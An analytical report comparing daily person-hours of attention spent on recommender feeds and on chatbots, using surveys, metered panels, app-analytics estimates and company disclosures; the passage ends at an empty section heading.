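# How much human attention passes through recommender systems and through conversational AI each day

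## What is being compared, and in what units

Recommender systems and conversational AI are two kinds of artificial intelligence that very large numbers of people use every day. A recommender system selects and orders items for a person from a pool too large to look through. Such systems choose the posts people see on Facebook, the next video on TikTok, the rows of films on Netflix and the products on Amazon's front page. Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot or assistant, generates replies to what a person writes or says. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Which of the two takes up more of people's time, and by how much, depends a good deal on what is counted.

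### How a feed and a reply come about

When someone opens Facebook, the software first gathers the posts it could show from friends, followed pages and joined groups, leaving out posts that moderators or their tools have flagged. A fast model that uses little compute cuts these to about 500. Other models then estimate how likely the user is to scroll past each post, click on it, watch it and so on. The system combines these estimates into one relevance score per post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the mix so that, for example, several videos do not appear in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes these steps for accounts the user already follows. A separate system picks suggested posts from other accounts.

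In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown reproduces a simplified formula for scoring posts. It adds 1 times the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, then subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Without viewing time and the deductions, a made-up post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 0.5% of a share scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.18. Another with chances of 5%, 2% and 2% scores 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.31, so it ranks higher in the feed even though the user is only half as likely to like it. The company chooses the weights and estimates the probabilities from past behavior. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post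 below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

A ranking decision is one scoring or ordering of candidates for one person. Opening an app once can count as one decision (the request), a few dozen (the slots filled) or several hundred (the candidates scored).

A chatbot composes each reply instead of sorting through finished ones. The program splits the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. It picks one with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete, according to the University of Central Florida's *How do generative AI tools like ChatGPT work*. A model that writes one token at a time may still plan ahead.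 In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the company's model Claude as it wrote a couplet and found representations of candidate rhyme words before it began the second line.

A recommender passes along items that already exist, while a chatbot composes something new. This distinction is workable, but not everybody draws it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) calls both assistants and recommendation systems "recommenders", and covers social media, online shopping, urban mapping and generative AI. This report separates them because they differ in who sets the subject. A chatbot's user normally asks for something, while a feed needs no request. According to the Knight Institute's essay, a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search term narrows what a search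 engine can return.

### Reach, exposure, attention and influence

Reach is the number of different people who use or see a system in a given period. For example, Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that 3.6 billion people use at least one of the company's apps each day. Someone who opens WhatsApp once to answer a message counts as much as someone who scrolls Instagram all evening.

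Exposure is the number of items shown to a person. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) counts a "content view" whenever content appears in a user's Feed, whether or not anyone reads it. Attention is what the person gives to each item, and it declines down the page. Engineers often account for this decline in measures of ranking quality by weighting the item in position n by 1/log₂(n + 1). *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) uses the same formula in a general model of who controls attention online. The first item gets a weight of 1, the third a half and the seventh a third, so seven exposures amount to well under seven times the attention the first item gets.

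Nobody can observe attention directly in billions of people, so this report uses time as a proxy. The unit is the person-hour, which is one hour of one person's time. If a billion people spend six minutes each, the total is 100 million person-hours. Time is an imperfect proxy because an app can be open while its user is looking at something else.

Influence is the change a system makes to what people do or believe, compared with a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed or no app at all.

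An invented user, Ana, shows how far these can drift apart in a day.

| What Ana uses | Items she is exposed to | Time | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video app | 90 videos of 20 seconds | 30 minutes | Television for most of the half hour |
| Facebook | 40 posts | 10 minutes | She hears a cousin's news a day later |
| Recommended playlist at work | 45 songs | 3 hours | Other songs |
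| Chatbot | 1 reply | 2 minutes | She signs a lease that she now turns down |

The four are equal in reach, since each has one user. The video app leads on exposure and the playlist on hours, but the only decision that changed was the one Ana took to the chatbot. The opposite could easily happen on Tuesday. She might spend an hour having the chatbot tidy sentences she would have tidied herself, and go to a doctor because of one recommended video about a mole.

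### Three meanings of "mediated"

Mediated attention is time spent on material that an AI system selected or generated. For feeds, this can mean at least three things, and each gives a different number for Ana's 40 minutes on the video app and Facebook.

In the broadest sense, all time on a ranked surface counts, so the answer is 40 minutes. This includes time on posts from a cousin whom Ana chose to follow, because people do not reach the end of their feeds and the order has a large effect on which followed accounts they see. According to the Knight Institute's essay, Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Ordinary figures on time per app come closest to this sense, although they also include private messages and other parts of an app that do not use a recommender.

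A narrower count includes only items from accounts the user does not follow. If everything Ana watched on her video app came from such accounts, along with 4 of her 10 minutes on Facebook, her total is 34 minutes. Meta's content report breaks down views in Facebook's Feed in the United States by source. In the second quarter of 2026, recommended posts from unconnected sources made up 36.6% of views, down from 39.0% in the first quarter. Friends' posts made up 20.2%, groups 14.6% and followed public accounts 14.8%; the rest came from minor products and logging discrepancies. These shares count views, not minutes, and omit advertisements and everything outside Feed.

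Figures for shares of time come from an antitrust case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In November 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in that case that social networking and social media were no longer distinct. The court found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, as SpaceDaily reported. The other 83% and 93% include content from accounts that users deliberately follow, such as a football club or a newspaper, so they don't measure time spent on content from strangers. Reels, Instagram's short videos, account for half of all time on the app, according to an estimate in EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case*, but some Reels also come from followed accounts.

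The strictest sense counts only the time that people would not have spent without the ranking. Suppose Ana scrolls for 40 minutes but would have scrolled for 25 with a plain chronological feed. Then the ranking accounts for 15 minutes. This figure depends on the alternative chosen. Facebook's "Following" view, which shows posts in reverse date order with no recommended posts, is one alternative. Removing an entire app is a different comparison, and so is removing ranking from all apps at once. According to the court's opinion, as quoted in Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025), when TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, then to Instagram, then to YouTube. Much of TikTok's time was therefore extra for TikTok but not for recommender systems as a group. The episode cannot isolate the effect of ranking, since the videos disappeared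 too.

For a chatbot, the first two senses are the same, because the whole reply is generated and there are no followed accounts. The third can be negative. If Ana spends two minutes with a chatbot instead of twenty minutes reading web pages, the chatbot has mediated two minutes and reduced her screen time by eighteen.

### Borderline cases

Most borderline cases can be classified by what the person receives. An ordered set of existing items counts as recommender use, and a reply composed for them counts as conversational AI, whatever kind of model produces it. X, formerly Twitter, now ranks posts with a transformer (the neural-network design behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists among its signals a rating of each post's quality that comes purely from a language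 model. Users of both still get a feed, so the time counts as recommender time.

The test also applies to feeds of generated video. If a ranking system decides what plays next, the viewing time counts as recommender time, regardless of who or what made the video. Classifying time by the video's maker would soon become unworkable, because hundreds of millions of people a day watch AI-translated videos, according to Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance*, and few would call that a conversation. A video that a user asks a chatbot to make is a reply, so it counts as conversational AI.

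Time spent on search should be split by type of result. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a traditional search engine ranks whole pages, while AI search tools take pieces from several pages and recombine them. Time spent reading the generated summary counts as conversational AI, while time spent on the ranked links is listed separately as search, outside the main recommender total, because the results depend so much on the user's query. If the data give only one figure for a search engine, it should be listed by itself, outside both totals.

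When an assistant is built into a messaging app, only the minutes people spend exchanging messages with the assistant count as conversational AI use. Chats between people count toward neither conversational AI nor recommender systems, so Meta's figure of 3.6 billion daily users, which includes WhatsApp, does not measure the reach of its recommenders or its chatbot.

Spotify's playlists are recommendations by any definition, but this report lists listening hours separately from the main total. Ana played her three hours of songs in the background while she worked, so adding them to her screen time would count some hours twice.

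Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person watching. OpenAI already lists multi-step tasks across tools among ChatGPT's ordinary uses. For these, we count only the person's time. If Ana spends four minutes giving instructions and six reading the result, that counts as ten minutes of human attention, even if the agent spent all night rewriting her company's accounts. As more work moves to agents, hours of human attention will become a worse measure of how much an AI system has done.

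### Where the hour count came from

People who compare AI systems by hours often start from an estimate in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a May 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vendrov and Nixon wanted to show that making recommenders serve their users better was worth the effort of people trying to do the most good. They cited about 1 billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, more than 1 billion on YouTube in 2019, and 140 million on Netflix in 2017. They then worked with 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million user-years every year.

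The items add up to about 2.14 billion, so the working figure of 2.4 billion is 12% higher than their sum. Vendrov and Nixon do not explain the gap. The "more than" in YouTube's figure may cover some of it, and 2.4 billion is also convenient because dividing it by 24 gives exactly 100 million, while the listed items would give 89 million. The gap hardly matters for what they call an order-of-magnitude estimate. The conversion is correct if a user-year means a year of 24-hour days, in which case 100 million people would be using one of the three services at an average moment. If only 16 waking hours a day are counted, the same time would equal all the waking hours of 150 million people.

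More importantly, Vendrov and Nixon warn that "Not all of this time is powered by recommender systems." The total is plainly mediated time in the broadest sense, and presumably includes Facebook's messages, groups and searches. Their essay also gives no hours for Instagram or Twitter, though it names both as central examples of recommender systems, and it leaves out TikTok altogether. The total therefore both overcounts and undercounts time on recommender systems, and a total for 2026 has to start from newer figures.

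In comments on the essay, readers raised the question of what the alternative to recommendations would be. An engineer on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would prefer the recommendations of Netflix and YouTube to titles drawn at random. That is surely right, but it is a weak comparison, since no service would offer random titles. Another reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than the reader wanted. Those extra minutes are mediated time in the strictest sense, and the essay does not estimate what share of the 2.4 billion hours they make up.

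## What surveys and metered panels show

Researchers outside the companies can ask people how long they spend on feeds and chatbots, meter their devices, or estimate the time from other firms' data. The results vary widely. Estimates of a chatbot user's daily time in 2026 are about 7 minutes in one source, just over 30 in another and about an hour in a third, and all three may well be right.

### Asking people

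In a recall survey, people are asked something like "How long do you spend on social media on a typical day?" To answer, a person has to decide which day is typical, remember dozens of short visits and add them up. Few people can do that, so most guess, often in round numbers. They also differ over what counts as social media, such as whether to include WhatsApp or YouTube. If respondents estimate their time on each app separately and the analyst adds up the answers, small errors can accumulate in the total.

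*Digital 2026* (2025), an annual compilation by Meltwater and We Are Social, draws on surveys by the research firm GWI, among other data. It reports that the typical internet user spends more than 2.5 hours a day on social and video platforms. Women aged 16 to 24 spend the most, at 3 hours and 40 minutes.

The compilation also counts 5.66 billion social media "user identities", equal to 68.7% of the world's population. This may exceed the number of people using social media, since a baker with a private account and one for the bakery has two identities. Multiplying 5.66 billion by 2.5 hours would be a mistake for that reason, and because the 2.5 hours describe internet users, not accounts. Adding up the platforms' user counts would be much worse, because the typical social media user is on 6.75 platforms a month.

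Time diaries avoid some of these problems. Respondents write down what they did during one day, in order, with starting times. The entries have to fit into 24 hours, so it is hard to overstate one activity without leaving out another. But diaries miss short and simultaneous activities. Someone who checks Instagram for 90 seconds at a bus stop will probably write "waiting for the bus", and someone who scrolls while watching a football match will write "television".

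A survey that asks only about yesterday has part of the diary's advantage. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, did this in its 2026 census of young people's media use, a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), those who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it, with little difference between teens and tweens (ages 9 to 12).

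That hour covers only people who used a chatbot that day, who are probably a minority, since only 47% of teens and 26% of tweens use AI at least weekly. If, hypothetically, a quarter of teens used it on a given day, the average across all teens would be 15 minutes. The hour is also based on fewer answers than the rest of the survey. The margin of error is about 3 points for percentages based on all 1,211 respondents, and larger for results based only on those who used a chatbot the day before.

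By comparison, a typical teen spends about eight hours a day with screen media for entertainment, and a typical tween about five. Young people don't seem very attached to the chatbots they use. Only 11% of teen users enjoy AI "a lot". Asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of tweens and 32% of teens chose YouTube. One explanation the institute offers is that young people treat AI as a tool, like a word processor.

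### Metering devices

Metered panels use software to record people's activity instead of relying on their memory. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) describes a panel run by Comscore, an American audience-measurement company. Comscore offers households free software and other incentives to install a program that tracks their browsing. For each website visit, the program logs the address, the time and the duration in seconds. Comscore then discards visits of under three seconds, filters out bots and ends a session after 30 minutes without activity.

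Such a log is far more precise than a guess, but it records what a machine does. If someone opens a page and goes off to cook, some of the cooking time may count as browsing. The log covers a household computer, so it does not show which family member was using it. The data do not include phones, and Blank and colleagues also removed computers labeled as work-owned.

People who accept tracking in return for free software are not representative of the country either. Households headed by someone aged 45 to 54 make up 39% of the sample, but only 18% of American households that use the internet. Those headed by someone 65 or over make up 14% of the sample and 25% of the population. Blank and colleagues correct for this by weighting each household so that the sample matches census data on age and income together. If they weighted by age alone, each household in the younger group would count as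 0.46 of a household, and each in the older group as 1.84. Weighting can't correct for differences between 70-year-olds who install tracking software and 70-year-olds who refuse.

The best test of recall would be to survey people whose devices are also metered. Blank and colleagues instead compare their Comscore panel with surveys of other people, which is a rougher test. The Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT, but only 9.3% of households in the panel had used it by the end of 2023. The panel's figure was 16.3% by the end of 2024, while in another survey from that autumn, 33.7% of respondents had used some generative AI tool outside work.

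Households should score higher than individuals, since a visit by any one family member is enough. Phones, work computers and chatbots other than ChatGPT probably explain most of the gap. Respondents may even understate their use, because some people think using AI looks bad. Blank and colleagues mention this bias as a weakness of surveys. All these figures concern whether people had ever used a chatbot, which is much easier to remember than how many minutes they spent using one.

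In the same panel, ChatGPT's share of browsing time rose from 0.14% at the end of 2023 to 0.40% a year later. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share for language-model tools, 2.9%, in desktop browsing data from a newer panel, the National Internet Observatory. News took 2.5% of the time, social media 25.3% and email 24.9%. Gmail alone took 16.4%, more than any other platform.

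The 2.9% is about seven times Comscore's figure for late 2024. Chatbot use grew substantially in between, and the newer figure covers all language-model tools, while Comscore's covers only ChatGPT. The samples also differ, because Blank and colleagues kept only households already in the panel in 2021, which would leave out many students who have since bought their first computer.

UK adults spend four and a half hours a day online, 10 minutes more than a year earlier, according to *From apps to AI search* (2025) from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Over half of that time goes to services owned by Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, including 51 minutes on YouTube. The YouTube figure excludes viewing on television sets, so the real total is higher.

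Ofcom reports 1.8 billion UK visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024. With about 55 million adults in the UK, the 2025 figure is roughly one visit per adult per week. Converting visits into minutes is difficult because the length of a chatbot visit is uncertain. Visit counts also exclude the reading of AI overviews, the generated summaries that now appear above the links in about 30% of UK searches. Time spent reading them is counted as time on Google.

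### Apps and websites worldwide

The main worldwide figures come from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, which estimates national totals from a panel of mobile app users. According to its *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026), people spent 5.3 trillion hours in mobile apps in 2025, nearly 2.5 trillion of them on social media. Its *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) reports 48 billion hours in generative AI apps, about 3.6 times as many as in 2024. That averages nearly 6.8 billion hours a day for social media and about 130 million for generative AI.

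The social media category fits recommender systems fairly well. It includes YouTube, its largest app by time spent, and leaves out WhatsApp and other messaging apps, which have their own category. But it also includes private messages on Instagram and excludes Netflix. For China, the estimates cover iPhones but not the third-party stores where Android users there get their apps. They therefore miss much of the time spent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on Chinese chatbots.

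Sensor Tower estimates that the average mobile user spends more than 90 minutes a day on social media. *Digital 2026* reports more than 2.5 hours for the typical internet user. Part of the difference must come from computers and televisions, which an app panel does not cover. Some may come from the survey's wider category of "social and video platforms", and some from the many Chinese users whom Sensor Tower omits. Respondents' faulty memory could account for the rest, but these data aren't enough to measure its effect.

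Time spent in social media apps rose by only about 5% in 2025, but that amounted to 108.0 billion extra hours, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category*, which uses Sensor Tower's data. Time spent in AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, rose by 30.3 billion hours. Social media's increase was more than twice the total time people spent in all generative AI apps.

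Sensor Tower puts the growth of AI assistants at 426%. If that growth equals 30.3 billion hours, assistants accounted for about 7 billion hours in 2024 and 37 billion of the 48 billion hours spent in "generative AI apps" in 2025. The other 11 billion hours, about a fifth of the total, went to companion apps, image and music generators and similar apps, and some of that time was not spent in conversation.

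These estimates change from one report to the next. In 2025, Sensor Tower estimated that people spent 15.6 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of that year (TechChannel News, *People spend 15.6b hours on GenAI apps in first half of 2025*). In June 2026, it put the same six months at 17.2 billion hours, 10% more, and projected 36 billion for the first half of 2026 (Sensor Tower, 2026). The revision is small compared with the growth, but large enough that it is unwise to read much into a difference of a few percent.

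A larger problem is that app figures leave out websites. Sensor Tower counts about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026, while its projection for apps implies about 18 billion hours in an average quarter. People scroll mainly on phones but do much of their chatting with AI on computers. They spend about 9 minutes on social media for every minute on language-model tools in the National Internet Observatory's desktop data, compared with about 50 for every minute in generative AI apps in Sensor Tower's mobile data.

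The website hours need some caution, though. Sensor Tower counts more than 67 billion visits in that quarter, so an average visit lasted about 20 minutes. App sessions averaged less than 3 minutes in 2025, with 48 billion hours spread over more than a trillion sessions. People may use computers for longer tasks, but part of the 20 minutes could also be time when a chatbot's tab was open while its user worked on something else.

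The estimates can also be compared as shares of all web use. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) puts total web time across 56 markets at 1.6 trillion hours in 2025, or about 400 billion a quarter. If the AI figure covers similar markets, 23 billion hours would be nearly 6% of the quarterly total, twice the 2.9% that Lazer and colleagues found on American desktops. Both figures are far above what Comscore recorded in 2024, so AI use has clearly grown, but its level on computers is uncertain by a factor of about two.

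### The hours in companion apps

Companion apps, in which people talk to an invented character, need a separate check because figures for them differ by a factor of ten. DatingNews, a website about dating, gives Sensor Tower's US figures as about 580 million hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in 2026. If the second figure also covers one quarter, it comes to about 1.8 minutes per American adult per day:

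705 million hours ÷ 90 days ÷ 267 million adults × 60 ≈ 1.8 minutes

Some accounts instead give 6.7 billion hours for the first quarter of 2026, which would be about 17 minutes a day per American adult. That is hard to believe for companions alone, because it would be more than a third of the time people worldwide spend in generative AI apps in a quarter, and more than EMARKETER estimates for all chatbot use by American adults. Either the figure is wrong or it includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

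The smaller number fits better with Sensor Tower's own categories, which list ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as "AI Assistants" and apps such as Character AI and PolyBuzz separately as "AI Companions". Even by the smaller number, people spent more time on companion apps than on dating and social discovery apps, which Americans used for 280 million hours. According to DatingNews, 12% of the 18- to 24-year-olds whom Sensor Tower surveyed had used a companion app in the previous three months, but only a third of those users, or about 4% of the age group, were looking for companionship.

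### A composite estimate

EMARKETER, a market-research company, estimates the time spent on each media activity by combining other firms' estimates, company reports, interviews and trends in device ownership, rather than by running a panel of this kind. According to its *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity*, the average US adult spends 16 minutes a day on chatbots and other dedicated generative AI services, while the average among users is over 30 minutes. These figures imply that at most slightly more than half of adults count as users.

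Generative AI ranks last among the activities EMARKETER tracks but is growing fastest. The company credits it with ending a 15-year decline in time spent on computers. That fits Sensor Tower's large website figures, although the two sources are not fully independent because EMARKETER's analysts use other firms' data.

A composite estimate can cover phones, computers and televisions together, but outsiders cannot easily trace its errors. If two of the sources share a bias, for example because both miss AI use on work computers, averaging them does not remove it. Rounding to the nearest minute makes the result look more exact than it can be.

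EMARKETER also counts multitasked time once for each medium, so an hour on a phone in front of the television counts as one hour of phone and one hour of television (*Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026*, 2026). Counted this way, Americans spend 13.5 hours a day with media. If none of those hours overlapped, someone who slept for eight hours would have only two and a half waking hours without media.

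The rule of counting overlapping activities in full matters more when adding activities up than when comparing two of them. If Ana scrolls through Instagram for half an hour with the television on, the full half hour counts toward Instagram, as it would on a metered phone. But it also counts toward television, so her total for the day exceeds the time she was awake and looking at something. A time diary that records only main activities undercounts instead, and might record none of her Instagram time. The rule probably adds less to chatbots' totals than to those of feeds or radio, because typing a question takes more attention than having something on in the background.

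### Why minutes per user disagree

The three figures for a chatbot user's day differ partly because the sources define "user" differently. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly averages per user as about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. The ChatGPT average equals about 7 minutes a day. EMARKETER's users average over 30 minutes a day, and the young people in the Common Sense survey spent about an hour.

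Someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour on three or four days a month uses it for about 215 minutes in total. That is an hour per day of use, but 7 minutes a day averaged over the whole month. Sensor Tower's 7 minutes include people who opened the app once in the month. The survey's hour includes only people who had used AI the day before, which makes frequent users much more likely to be counted.

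Each Sensor Tower average covers one service and users worldwide, while EMARKETER's covers all chatbots but only Americans. Someone who uses ChatGPT on their phone and Claude at work therefore appears in two Sensor Tower averages, with part of their chatbot time in each.

Feeds present the same problem. *Digital 2026* reports that the typical TikTok user spends 1 hour and 37 minutes a day in the platform's Android app. That figure excludes people who don't use TikTok, so it can't be compared with EMARKETER's 16 minutes, which cover every adult. It could be compared with the 30 minutes if the two firms agreed on how often someone must open an app to count as a user. An average over a whole population is the safest basis for calculating total person-hours, because the number of people is known. An average per user is safe only with a count of users based on the same definition.

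### Differences by age

Age affects what people do online more than how long they spend on some of the largest services. Ofcom reports that British children aged 8 to 14 spend about 48 minutes a day on YouTube, close to the 51 minutes adults spend. They also spend 45 minutes on Snapchat, though much of that time may go to messaging friends rather than watching ranked videos. Their total time online, excluding games consoles, rises from about two hours a day at ages 8 and 9 to four hours at 13 and 14.

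On American desktops, Lazer and colleagues found these differences between the youngest and the oldest adults:

| Share of desktop time | Under 30 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 11% | 36.7% |
| YouTube | 13% | 6% |
| Facebook | 2% | 14% |
| Google Docs, Drive, Classroom and similar | 9% | 3% |
| ChatGPT | 3% | under 1% |
| News sites | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Young adults spend at least three times as large a share of their desktop time on ChatGPT as the oldest group does. They also use recommender systems. Facebook accounts for only 2% of their desktop time, but they spend twice the oldest group's share on YouTube, and they do much of their scrolling on phones, which these data leave out.

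In the Common Sense survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular services require users to be at least 13. Younger and richer American households took up ChatGPT faster, and Blank and colleagues found that the gaps by age and income widened through 2024.

Generative AI apps as a group have a young audience, though app rankings can make it look older. In late 2025, according to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT was among the ten most widely used apps for American Android users aged 35 to 54 but not for those aged 18 to 34. ChatGPT ranked lower among the younger users because they use more of the competing apps, such as Discord and Snapchat.

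### Where the time saved by ChatGPT goes

Using a chatbot can also change how much time people spend on other activities. Ana saved eighteen minutes by asking a chatbot, but this reduces her screen time only if she then puts the screen away. Blank and colleagues used the Comscore panel to study what households did next.

Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would mislead. Someone who starts a degree, for example, may take up ChatGPT and change their browsing habits in the same month because of the degree. Blank and colleagues therefore looked for a factor that made households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but was fixed before it existed. They used a language model to list five main activities for each website and mark those that ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five out of five, YouTube one and Facebook zero. A household's exposure is the share of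 its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five.

Exposure predicted adoption, though not strongly. Households with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Blank and colleagues then compared how browsing changed in more and less exposed households and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if exposure affected later changes in browsing solely through ChatGPT use.

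They found that adoption didn't change the time people spent on productive sites, such as those for study, job search, shopping and looking up information, even when time on ChatGPT was included. Leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by 21, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

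The productive share of browsing fell while productive time stayed the same because total browsing time grew. Out of 100 minutes of browsing in 2021, about 55 went to productive sites and 12 to leisure sites other than pornography. If that leisure time rises to 54 minutes and nothing else changes, the total becomes 142 minutes. Productive time is still 55 minutes, but its share drops from 55% to 39%, while the leisure share rises from 12% to 38%.

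A 4.5-fold increase is very large, and the small difference between households behind it is reason for caution. If 2.5 points of extra adoption go with a 4.5-fold increase per adopter, then households one standard deviation apart in exposure differed by only about 4% in the growth of their leisure browsing. The estimate comes from attributing that whole difference to the few extra adopters, so a small influence from elsewhere would distort it badly.

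Schooling is one possible alternative explanation. Many children were studying from home in 2021, and the online school platform Edgenuity is among the most used sites in the high-exposure group. Families who relied on it may have moved toward leisure sites as their children returned to classrooms or graduated, regardless of ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues control for the broad composition of each household's browsing and compare households of similar age and income in the same region. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

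Blank and colleagues do have separate evidence for the mechanism. The sites people visited within 30 minutes of using ChatGPT were mostly productive ones. Time spent on sites also fell most for the kinds a chatbot can replace, such as search and news. Using a model of how households divide their time, they estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. This range depends on the model's assumptions as well as the browsing data, because the panel does not record whether anyone finished the homework or found the job.

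Stanford University (2026) summarized the finding as people spending the time they saved on digital chores on leisure, not on education or new skills. Facebook was the largest leisure site in 2021, followed by Instagram. The study classed YouTube as mixed-use, so it did not count as leisure. If the extra leisure time is split among sites as it was in 2021, some of the time people save with chatbots goes to ranked feeds. The panel did not cover phones, where the share could be higher or lower.

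## What companies disclose about users and time

Platforms can measure their own use without surveys or panels because their servers log every visit on phones, computers and televisions. A company can calculate its daily person-hours by multiplying its average number of daily users by the average time each spends per day. Most companies publish only one of these numbers or neither.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, publishes both. In the third quarter of 2025 its main app had about 416 million daily users, who spent an average of 134 minutes a day on it:

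416 million users × 134 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 930 million person-hours a day

That is more than a third of the 2.4 billion hours that Vendrov and Nixon used in 2019 as the total for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. The multiplication is valid because both figures use the same definition of a user. Duplicate accounts don't change the total, because if someone splits an hour between two accounts, the company counts two users with half an hour each. But the 930 million hours also include messages and shopping, so they are mediated time only in the broadest sense.

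### Meta's daily people

Meta counted 3.64 billion "daily active people" in the third quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. In its securities filings, Meta defines a daily active person as someone who visits Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp at least once in a day while logged in. Many people have accounts on several of these apps, so Meta must estimate which accounts belong to the same person. Its figure for a quarter can also cover a single month, as with the 3.60 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the second quarter, which was the average for June.

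Until early 2024, Meta also published the number of daily users for Facebook alone, last reported as 2.11 billion, which showed roughly how many people opened an app built around a ranked feed. It now publishes only a combined figure for its apps, so growth in WhatsApp could hide a decline in Facebook.

On earnings calls, Meta's executives often give the percentage by which time spent has grown, but not the total. A 5% increase could mean an extra minute and a half on 30 minutes a day, or an extra three minutes on an hour. The total can't be calculated from the number of people who use Meta's apps each day either, because 3.64 billion people would spend about 600 million hours at 10 minutes each, but 3.64 billion hours at an hour each.

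Ad counts give indirect evidence of time spent. In the third quarter, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and had 3% more daily users, so the average person saw about 7% more ads. People may have spent longer in the apps, or Meta may have fitted in more ads per minute, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube sometimes publishes hours watched. In 2017 it announced that people were watching a billion hours a day across all devices, and it later announced the same figure for television sets alone. The total for all devices must now be well above a billion, but YouTube has not published an updated figure. Its annual letter, *From the CEO* (2026), mentions AI's role in recommending the next video but gives no total for watch time.

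Some press reports, such as PPC Land's, attribute the billion daily hours of YouTube viewing on televisions to "TV screens in the United States alone"; PPC Land dates the milestone to December 2024. But on a call about the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Americans watch over 200 million hours a day in their living rooms, according to Miami Herald's *Google's CEO just dropped a wild new YouTube number* (2026). Both figures can be right only if viewing on American televisions fell by about 80% in little more than a year, while YouTube was advertising its growth there.

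The billion hours of YouTube watched on television each day must be a worldwide figure, with Americans accounting for roughly a fifth. The United States has about 131 million households, so a billion hours in that country alone would be 7.6 hours per household per day, including households that never watch YouTube on television. Pichai's 200 million hours come to about 92 minutes per household, which is high but believable.

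Television hours are also hard to convert into person-hours, because YouTube can log how long a video plays but not how many people are watching. If three people watch together for an hour, they spend three person-hours, but YouTube logs one hour of playback. PPC Land quotes Kurt Wilms, who manages YouTube's television product, as saying that viewers told YouTube they like watching Shorts, its short vertical videos, on television with friends and family. Wilms also cited studies in which nine out of ten people watching television had a phone in their hand, so some of those television hours are also hours on Instagram or TikTok.

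Alphabet has commercial reasons to publicize this figure in particular. Brands pay more for ads on televisions than on phones, and Pichai gave the 200 million hours figure shortly before YouTube's yearly presentation to ad buyers in May.

### Views

YouTube reports Shorts usage in views, at over 200 billion a day. Since March 2025 it has counted a view each time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum viewing time, so someone who flicks past six videos to reach one they like generates seven views. The looser rule may explain part of the rise from about 70 billion views a day in early 2024.

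If the average view lasts 5 seconds, 200 billion daily views of Shorts make about 280 million hours a day. If it lasts 20 seconds, they make 1.1 billion, about as much as all of YouTube had each day in 2017. Either average could be right. The only published total of hours spent watching Shorts covers just televisions, where people watch 2 billion hours a month, or about 66 million a day.

YouTube's letter contains one figure that sets a firm minimum for viewing time. In December 2025, more than 6 million people a day watched at least 10 minutes of automatically dubbed video, which adds up to at least a million person-hours a day. A count of people who pass a stated time threshold is much more useful for estimating time than a count of views, although this one covers only a small part of the site.

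### Daily, weekly and monthly users

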